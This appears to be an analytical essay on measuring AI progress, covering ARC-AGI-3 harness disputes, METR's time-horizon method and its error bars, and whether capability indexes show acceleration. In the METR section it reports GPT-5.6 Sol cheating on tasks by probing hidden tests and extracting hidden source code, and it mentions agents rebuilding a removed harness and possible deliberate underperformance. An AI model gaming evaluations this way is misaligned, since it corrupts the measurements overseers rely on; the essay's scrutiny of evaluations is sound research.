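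Wu (2026), in *Kepler*, also got 100% from Opus 5, using a harness in which the model writes its theory of a game as a program and checks it against what has happened. Wu reports some failures that call for caution about such scores. One perfect run was invalid because the games' source code had leaked to the agent. In a comparison meant to run without the harness, the agents rebuilt it, which shows how hard it can be to remove a harness from a model that can write software.

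Opus 4.8, a model from the spring, had an official public score of 4.9%. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran it on the public games in Claude Code, a general-purpose harness, and it scored 44.3%. That is about what Opus 5 scored on these games in the official harness in July. Opus 4.8 scored 59.3% in VISTA, and 77.5% in a version that also let it write its own tools during play.

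The comparison with official scores isn't entirely fair. Opus 4.8 had up to 2,000 actions and received feedback on its results during the run, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues report the best score it reached at any point. Han and colleagues found that looser limits added only four points for Sol, but reporting the best score could add more.

With that reservation, four of these results make up a complete comparison on the public games:

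| Public games | Official harness | VISTA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40.7% | 100% |

The newer model alone adds 36 points, the harness alone adds 54, and only 5 points require both. So for Anthropic's models on the public games, more than half of the rise was available before Opus 5 existed. The rise cannot be split in log-odds, because a score of 100% has infinite log-odds.

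Doing well on the game bp35 apparently took a stronger model as well as a better harness. Opus 4.6 scored 0% on it in the Duke harness, even though the same harness took the model to 97.1% on a variant of another game, tr87. Opus 4.8 scored no higher than 9% on bp35 in any of the four setups that Wang, Zhu and colleagues tried. Opus 5 got full marks on it in VISTA.

The Duke harness carried over to one new game and failed on another. The researchers who built it had worked on ls20, ft09 and vc33, but not on the two new games, tr87 and bp35. ARC Prize cites this as evidence that handcrafted harnesses fail on unfamiliar games, but the result is more mixed than the paper's conclusion suggests. There is somewhat better evidence that VISTA generalizes, since it also raised Sol's scores on browser games and visual puzzles from three other benchmarks.

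This evidence doesn't show how much of the semi-private record could have been reached earlier. The semi-private games are harder than the public ones, which the people who built the newer harnesses could study. A simple test would be to run Sol or Opus 5 on the semi-private games with retained reasoning, but nobody seems to have published such a run. ARC Prize's results still list Sol at 7.78% and Opus 5 at 30.16%.

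Its absence also makes it difficult to assess ARC Prize's judgement that Astra is "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities". In the standard harness, Astra's rise was in line with the previous ones. Its striking score came from the Provider Adapter, where no earlier record holder has an official semi-private score for comparison. ARC Prize also points to Astra's efficiency, since it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. In VISTA, Opus 5 had already used 57% fewer actions than people on the public games. Astra's clear advance was to achieve similar efficiency on unseen games with only a working memory.

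### Which harness is fair

OpenAI argues that tests should use retained reasoning and compaction, because those settings best match how people use its models in practice.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. More fundamentally, ARC Prize wants to measure how well a system copes with something it was not prepared for, and believes that a future general intelligence should manage with a minimal interface. The standard harness gives the model everything it needs to solve each game and lets it decide what to write down. Astra's 62.7% shows that a model can score well by taking good notes.

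François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, took a position between the two. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He allowed general-purpose settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that any customer could switch on. He accepted that companies would then run under different conditions, as long as the settings and the cost were clear.

This seems the right place to draw the line. Retained reasoning and summaries add no knowledge about the games, and they help on many kinds of long tasks. ARC Prize's policy is also to give people and machines the same test as nearly as it can. The people who set the human baseline could remember what they were thinking one move earlier, so a harness that lets the model do the same is arguably closer to the human test than one that makes it rely on notes.

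The best argument for keeping the standard harness is that if every company supplies its own memory system, outsiders can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or from better summarising software, because they can't see inside either. But even the standard harness may have put some companies at a disadvantage. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had accessed OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Claude's already offered. If it did, some of Opus 5's lead over Sol in July came from the interface.

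OpenAI's settings brought Sol roughly level with Opus 5 on the public games, where Sol scored 38.3% and Opus 5 scored 40.7% in the official harness. The claim that the settings put Sol ahead doesn't hold up because it compares Sol's score on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones.

ARC Prize decided in September to report both harnesses from then on and to label each score.

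### Training aimed at such games

Companies could also have raised their scores by training models on similar games, which the same-harness check can't detect. ARC Prize considers this overfitting even if the company never sees a test game. It designed the private sets to differ from the public one partly to reduce the benefit of such training.

Anthropic could have done such training, because Opus 5 was the first Claude model it developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, according to The Decoder. Anthropic has not explained the gain. The best evidence comes from Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4, a statistical tie with Fable 5 and with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one puzzle, built from common mechanics, before making a move,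 but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way.

Ning thinks this pattern fits a model trained on games of this type. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that one weak result on an unusual game could be a fluke, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though far less than on ARC-AGI-3. Both accounts could be true if Opus 5 reasons somewhat better in general and has also had a good deal of practice at this kind of game.

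TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced, with gains in some areas and losses in others. This is surprising given the rise from 8% to 63% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same harness. OpenAI may have trained Astra for games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Or Astra may have improved mainly at exploring and keeping track of unfamiliar situations over many steps, which might barely affect a broad index.

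Testing models on new games of a different kind would help distinguish between these explanations. The 55 fully private games are the closest available substitute, but ARC Prize reserves them for a competition in which entrants run open-weight models offline, so models like Astra and Opus 5 don't take part.

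## METR's time horizons: wide error bars on each new record

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 hit their ceiling within six months. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, which has no fixed ceiling. Its chart is among the most cited evidence on the speed of AI progress, but the recent records have very wide margins of error.

### How METR computes a time horizon

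METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of the tasks a model completes successfully 50% of the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. It doesn't measure how long the model can work on its own, and models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do.

METR measures a task's length by how long people take to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it hires professionals with about five years' experience and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which is distorted less by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would be. These people are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours. The suite that METR adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity,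 and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

Each model attempts every task about six times. METR then fits a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success $p$ to the task's length $t$:

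$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall from 4 to ¼, a factor of 16, while the tasks get 16 times longer, so $\beta$ is 1. Since the odds are 4 at half an hour, $h$ is 4 times half an hour, or 2 hours, even though the model never tried a two-hour task. Its 80% horizon is half an hour. A real fit uses all the tasks and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

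A two-hour horizon means a model succeeds on about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks on average, but its chance of success can vary widely from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it completed about a third on every attempt, another third on no attempts, and the rest on some attempts.

### Testing whether plain harnesses hide ability

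METR runs most models in one of two general-purpose harnesses. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before every step, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Companies have put far more work into harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex, so critics suspected that METR's harnesses led it to underestimate the models. If so, METR's chart would show new abilities late or miss them.

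In February 2026 METR tested this by running Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe. To check the differences, it repeatedly drew random samples from its results and recomputed the horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these resamples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe was probably the better harness for GPT-5, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

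Opus 4.5 still seemed to be improving in Claude Code when it reached the 8-million-token limit. METR therefore quadrupled the limit, but the model's time horizon barely changed.

The commercial harnesses may not have helped because they are designed mostly for people who check in on the work, whereas METR's tasks run without anyone watching. In the logs, GPT-5 in Codex would finish by offering to do more work, although there was no user to reply. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

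METR cautions that its adaptations of the two harnesses were rough, and that prompts that discouraged giving up early might have produced moderate gains. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for programming, might also suit Codex better, although METR doubts that it would more than double the time horizon. Failing to find a significant difference also does not show that the two harnesses are equal, particularly with estimates this noisy.

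However, other comparisons support the same conclusion. METR estimated the later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at under an hour in Codex and 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own harness, on slightly different sets of tasks. Opus 4.5 also gained little from Claude Code on the repaired version of CORE-Bench. But GPT-5.4 gained far more from Codex on that benchmark, so the result for two models from 2025 may not hold for newer ones.

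METR's procedure also deals fairly well with the number of attempts, though measurement is its main weakness. METR chooses a harness on a small set of development tasks before running the main test, and it averages over attempts instead of keeping the best.

### Why the estimate for Opus 4.6 was so uncertain

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

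The interval is so wide because the suite has few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR (2026) counted 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had timed people successfully on only five. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counted 19 tasks longer than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 completed 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

An invented model shows how much depends on those tasks. Suppose it completes 90% of one-hour tasks, and the only other information comes from eight-hour tasks:

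| Eight-hour tasks completed | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 5.8 hours | 8 hours | 13 hours | 30 hours | 280 hours |

With 20 eight-hour tasks that the model either can or can't do, the standard error on its success rate is about 11 points. A model with a true rate of 60% could therefore easily score 50% or 70%, which would put its horizon at 8 or 30 hours. The error is also larger on the high side, because a few extra successes flatten the curve and push its 50% point far beyond the longest task. METR labels measurements above 16 hours on this suite unreliable.

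Small choices in the analysis matter for the same reason. METR (2026) changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, which could only raise its success rate. Its estimated horizon still fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve no longer had to be shallow enough to allow for failures on easy tasks.

Leaving out the tasks METR had published lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine because the model is also strong on similar optimisation problems elsewhere.

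Whether Opus 4.6 was a jump at all depends on whether the public tasks are included. In January, METR estimated the doubling time at 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. At those rates, a five-hour horizon would have grown to between 7.5 and 9 hours by the time Opus 4.6 appeared. The model's horizon is above that range with the public tasks and slightly below it without them. The excess over the trend may well be a real improvement at one kind of task, but five tasks are too few to establish a break in general ability.

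The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that about 80% of individual times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest listed times are particularly likely to be too long, because an overestimate can put a task at the top of the list. METR's rough correction would shorten the best models' horizons by about 30%, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

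Another bias instead lowers the estimated horizons, because METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts, and people who failed might have needed longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for the failures raises horizons by 28–47%.

Even if the human times were exact, equal multiples wouldn't mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time and used a flexible curve instead, which predicted held-out results better. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are almost equally hard for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Within the flat range, a modest gain in ability can produce a large jump in a model's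 time horizon.

### Three estimates for one model

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon depended mostly on what METR did with runs in which the model cheated. In some, Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. In another, it dug out hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had run in ReAct, and calculated the horizon three ways:

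| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

None of these ways of scoring cheating runs is clearly right. Counting a run as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the runs out removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

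Counting cheating runs as successes had mattered far less a year earlier, when it raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. It mattered more for Sol because Sol cheated often and its horizon was close to the length of the suite's longest tasks, where a few results can change the estimate greatly.

METR judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based partly on other benchmarks and partly on the long-term trend. This was reasonable given the data, but evaluators who use the trend to interpret an unclear measurement are less likely to notice a model that departs from the trend.

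### Comparing models when both estimates are uncertain

Two models can be distinguishable even when their intervals overlap, because much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite, and METR tests all the models on the same ones. If the suite contains unusually easy long tasks, every strong model's horizon will be too high, but the ratio between two horizons may be about right.

Let $\sigma$ be the standard error of each model's log horizon and $\rho$ the correlation between the errors of models $A$ and $B$. The variance of the difference is

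$$\mathrm{Var}(\log h_A-\log h_B)=2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

Suppose each horizon has a 95% interval extending a factor of two either way. The ratio between two horizons would then be uncertain by a factor of 2.7 if their errors were independent, but only 1.4 if the errors had a correlation of 0.9. METR describes the errors as highly correlated but gives no figure, so 0.9 is only an illustration.

The errors don't cancel completely. When METR moved to its larger suite in January 2026, its estimates rose by 11% for Opus 4.5 and 55% for GPT-5, but fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4. The ratio of Opus 4.5's estimate to GPT-5's fell from 2.1 to 1.5. Estimates for models of different strength depend on different tasks, so changing the tasks affects them unequally.

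Even when models share errors, the highest estimate tends to be too high because it was selected for being the highest. If five models had equal horizons and the intervals above, the highest estimate would typically be about 50% too high with independent errors and about 14% too high with errors correlated at 0.9. Any error common to all five would also carry over fully to the record.

When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it also scored an imaginary agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. This agent's time horizon was about 10 hours, nearly four times that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR warns that the figure is strongly biased upwards, because the calculation uses the result of whichever agent was luckiest on each task. METR calculated it to show that its task suite could measure longer horizons than any model had yet reached.

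### The November 2026 update

METR replaced its suite with a harder one in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, which falls between METR's January estimates of 89 and 131 days.

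The old and new horizons don't form a single series. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to 27 hours in November would imply a doubling time of nearly eight months, not 3.6. The 12-hour estimate was probably too high, and a given horizon is probably harder to reach on the new suite, either of which would make growth look slower.

Cotra's forecasts show how one noisy record can mislead. In January 2026 Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. After the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra thought that forecast was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. November's 27-hour figure was close to the original forecast, although the two are only loosely comparable because the task suite had changed.

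The rate of growth is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler tried different ways of treating the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the doubling time. METR may have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which might change it, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that bias.

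At the current pace, a model released two months after the previous record holder should raise the record by about 47%. That is less than the error on many individual horizons, so one new measurement is rarely enough to show that progress has sped up. METR also doesn't measure every major model, and if it skips one that would have set a record, the next jump looks bigger. It had no published horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 when it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026.

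### How much ability remains unelicited

METR's harness test bears on a wider dispute about the "elicitation overhang", the latent ability in models that people already use.

Those who think the overhang is large argue that companies release models faster than anyone can learn to use them well, and that even an hour spent learning to write better prompts can greatly improve results. They also doubt that safety evaluators can find a model's limits, because an evaluator would have to be better at elicitation than the engineers who work with the model over the next several years, and building coding products isn't METR's main work. Some of the largest post-release gains, such as Sol's on ARC-AGI-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's on proof problems, support this view.

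The opposing view is that reinforcement learning has already drawn out most of what models can do on tasks with checkable answers. In this training, a model makes many attempts at a task and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. It also learns to use its tools and reasoning budget, so a clever harness can add less. Some who hold this view accept that spending far more computing power on each task could achieve results six to twelve months earlier, but usually at an impractical cost.

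Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) provides some evidence from the speed of progress. There had been reasonable arguments that scaling up reinforcement learning would bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025. Instead, horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, faster than the historical rate of every 210 days, and Greenblatt saw no very large jumps. If training had suddenly released a large reserve of ability, such a jump should have appeared on the chart. But training could also be releasing a reserve gradually, which would look the same on the chart as the growth of new ability.

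METR's harness test supports the second view for ordinary programming tasks, where swapping one competent harness for another made little difference. This result doesn't apply to harnesses that withhold something the model needs. A program can check ARC-AGI-3 answers, yet the standard harness greatly understated the model's ability by discarding its reasoning.

Any remaining overhang is most likely to be in messy tasks. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is poorly defined or takes months to judge, and developers have put less work into harnesses for such tasks. METR noted in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that agents able to solve hour-long coding problems still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in the November update, METR asked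 models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with company data on real work. At 80% reliability, Naam's horizons for the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because Naam extrapolated the longer horizons from a different index instead of using METR measurements, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. Still, much of a gap this large could come from either missing ability or poor elicitation.

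One way to estimate the largest possible overhang is to assume that, with ideal elicitation, a model would do as well on messy tasks as on the tasks it was trained for. METR reasoned similarly when it treated benchmark horizons as a rough upper bound on real-world ability. The bound would be too low if a model were unusually strong at a skill nobody had tried to elicit, or if it deliberately performed below its ability. The method also requires a benchmark whose tasks are long enough to measure how well the model does on the kinds of tasks it was trained for, and METR's were no longer long enough by the time METR tested Sol.

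## Capability indexes: whether progress sped up across many benchmarks

A capability index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. A poor harness or a lucky run on a single benchmark should barely change that number, so an index is useful for checking whether a series of jumps reflects faster progress overall. For example, GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor by 55 points on ARC-AGI-3 in the same harness, but the two models tied on the index from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester.

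### One ability number per model

A plain average of scores wouldn't work, because developers seldom test all models on the same benchmarks, and old benchmarks are too easy to separate new models. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It gives each model $m$ an ability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$:

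$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when the model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The steeper the slope, the more a small gain in ability raises the score.

With two models and two benchmarks, one can do the fit by hand:

| | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 2% |
| Model B | 88% | 50% |

The model has six unknowns (two abilities, two difficulties and two slopes) but only four scores. The scale has no fixed zero or unit, so we can set X's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, which leaves four unknowns. A scores 50% on X, which is 0 in log-odds, so A's ability is 0. B scores 88%, which is about 2 in log-odds, so B's ability is about 2. B scores 50% on Y, so Y's difficulty is also about 2. A's ability is two units below that, and A's 2% on Y is about −3.9 in log-odds, so Y's slope is 3.9/2, or about 2.

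Suppose Model C takes only Test Y and scores 88%, which is log-odds of 2. Dividing that by the slope of 2 puts C's ability one unit above Y's difficulty, at 3. The formula then predicts that C would score 95% on Test X, which it never took. Chains of such overlaps connect models from different years that have no benchmark in common.

Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks by least squares. Their capability estimates were 1.60 for GPT-4, 1.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.65 for GPT-5, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Epoch AI's public index rescales the estimates so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores about 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, a gain of about 17 points a year.

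One number can't describe a model completely. Claude models did better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Many of the scores also came from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models.

### Looking for a break in the trend

Ho and colleagues looked for a speed-up by fitting a line with one bend to the models that had set a new high on the index. The best fit put the bend in April 2024, with the slope rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is a 1.95-fold increase, just below their threshold of two. When they tried the method on artificial data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a detection would raise the odds of one by a factor of only 2.6.

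Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a stricter test. A bent line always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, because it can bend to follow the noise. Epoch AI therefore fitted each trend to the early data, predicted the later data, then added one more observation and repeated. It ranked the trends mainly by their prediction errors over the following six months.

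It compared eight trends, including a straight line, a line with at most one bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and several curves that steepen continuously. The bend had to earn its place under the Bayesian information criterion, which for a fit of this kind is

$$n\ln\frac{\text{RSS}}{n}+k\ln n$$

where $n$ is the number of data points, RSS the sum of squared errors and $k$ the number of parameters. Lower is better. With 20 data points, a bend adds two parameters (its date and the new slope), so it has to cut the squared error by at least 26%.

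The table gives the results for the four series, with dates and sizes from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* where it has them:

| Series | Speed-up | Size and date of the break |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Yes | 90% faster from April 2024 |
| METR's time horizons, in logarithms | Yes | 40% faster from October 2024 |
| Index of mathematics benchmarks | Yes | No date given |
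| Index built from WeirdML, a coding test | No | |

Across the three series that sped up, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the non-reasoning models. Several of the continuously steepening curves did about as well on individual series, so Epoch AI doesn't commit to a growth rate. A break is hard to detect in the WeirdML series because it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

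The April 2024 date looks odd, since OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, that September. The method may explain the difference. Suppose the trend jumps by $J$ at time $T$ and its slope rises from $a$ to $b$. A bent line that can't jump will tend to bend where the two lines cross, which is at

$$T-\frac{J}{b-a}$$

With Ho and colleagues' slopes, a jump of 0.14 units in September would move the bend five months earlier, to April. A jump of this size is quite plausible, because o3 and GPT-5 are 0.14 units apart on the same scale.

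### METR's assessment at Anthropic

METR looked for a later speed-up at Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares the company's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The earlier period starts at about the time of Epoch AI's break, so any acceleration after October 2025 would be in addition to that one.

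METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
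| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

METR also guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration came from AI helping Anthropic's researchers. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

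Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed this information because it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its overall conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing, but it adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

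Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 for one indicator from the private version of the same document. The distinction matters for safety decisions as well as forecasts. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

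A single large jump could produce part of the apparent acceleration. If an index rises by 15 points a year and one unusually large model adds another 8, that year's gain is 23 points, about 1.5 times the usual pace, even if the underlying trend hasn't changed. Claude Mythos Preview may have been such a model. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that its gain could be temporary if Anthropic used more compute than the company's own trend would predict, and that Anthropic's internal benchmarks might inflate the model's score.

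*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that a single step at Mythos could fit the public models alone, but says the newer internal models rule this out. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The LessWrong post *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart with both a step at Mythos and a steeper line afterwards. This also fits well, with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. So the evidence for some acceleration seems fairly good, but a lasting doubling of the pace is less certain. Mowshowitz also reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so the finding doesn't seem to reflect the team's expectations.

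### Training for tasks that are easy to check

All of these indexes lean towards mathematics and programming. Both suit reinforcement learning, so companies have trained their models hardest on the skills that the benchmarks measure. Epoch AI acknowledges this and says the speed-up may not extend to other work. It suggests that WeirdML shows no break because the test allows only five submissions and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on.

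This kind of training may also give only a temporary boost. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will slow once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of compute spending, since companies can't keep multiplying that share.

One reply is that faster progress at mathematics and programming is still real progress. But it doesn't show that AI is improving faster in general, which would take evidence from outside the benchmarks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looks at the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. That revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

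But Todd explains that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share does. Suppose OpenAI starts with 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while Anthropic starts with 10% and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue then grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth has sped up. The actual revenue figures are therefore weak evidence of acceleration.

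### Elicitation that improves everywhere at once

Averaging removes errors only if they are independent. If each of $k$ benchmark scores has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the average has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}}$$

If 25 benchmarks each have an error of 10 points, their average is off by 2 points when the errors are independent and by 5.7 when their correlation is 0.3. At that correlation, adding more benchmarks cannot reduce the error below about 5.5 points. Better harnesses, longer reasoning and larger budgets raise scores on most benchmarks together, so averaging the scores into an index does not remove their effect.

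Better elicitation would create a break only if its pace of improvement changed, though, because steady improvement adds the same amount to the slope before and after. Suppose better models add 10 points a year to an index and better elicitation adds 5, for a total of 15. The total would rise to 25 if the models' contribution rose to 20, or if elicitation's rose to 15 instead.

Running models from 2023 and 2024 in current harnesses could distinguish these cases. If the older models improved enough to straighten the trend, the break would reflect late elicitation. METR's comparison of harnesses on programming tasks suggests they wouldn't gain much there, but ARC-AGI-3 suggests they could gain a great deal on long tasks that require memory.

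### Trends made of records

Ho and colleagues' bent line and the usual chart of Epoch's index both use only models that beat every earlier model. Such a series is a running record, so it can rise faster just because more models are released.

Luck inflates the top score on a whole index only slightly. Epoch AI scores Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an interval of 151.5 to 158.4, which suggests a standard error of about 2 points. With an error of that size, the best of five equally good models would score about 2.3 points too high on average, and the best of 20 about 3.7. If the number of serious competitors rose from 5 to 20 in a year, luck would add 1.4 points to a normal yearly gain of about 17.

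Epoch AI also repeated its analysis with the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. In another version, it drew a line between successive records and used daily values from that line, so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress. Its overall conclusions stayed the same, which is a good answer to the objection about release counts.

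But the record can also start rising faster when no type of model has sped up. If one type gains 10 points a year and another starts lower but gains 20, the first type holds the record until the second overtakes it, and the record then rises twice as fast. Epoch AI's best-fitting description, which has separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, is close to this. The faster pace is still real, but it comes from a switch to a better method and doesn't necessarily mean progress will keep accelerating.

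### A scale without a natural unit

The zero and unit of Epoch's index are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius scale. This doesn't affect a claim that the rate of progress doubled, because changing the unit multiplies both slopes by the same amount. The shape of the curve that converts scores into abilities is a bigger problem, because nobody has measured it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the logistic curve is a convention and that other S-shaped curves could fit the benchmark data just as well.

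The invented models A, B and C show how much the choice can matter. The table refits their five scores with the logistic curve, with the Gumbel curve from extreme-value theory, and with the Gumbel curve turned around so that its longer tail is at the bottom:

| Curve | Gain from A to B | Gain from B to C |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Gumbel | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Reversed Gumbel | 1.1 | 0.35 |

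All three curves fit the scores exactly. If the models came out a year apart, the rate of progress halved, stayed constant or fell by more than two-thirds, depending on the curve.

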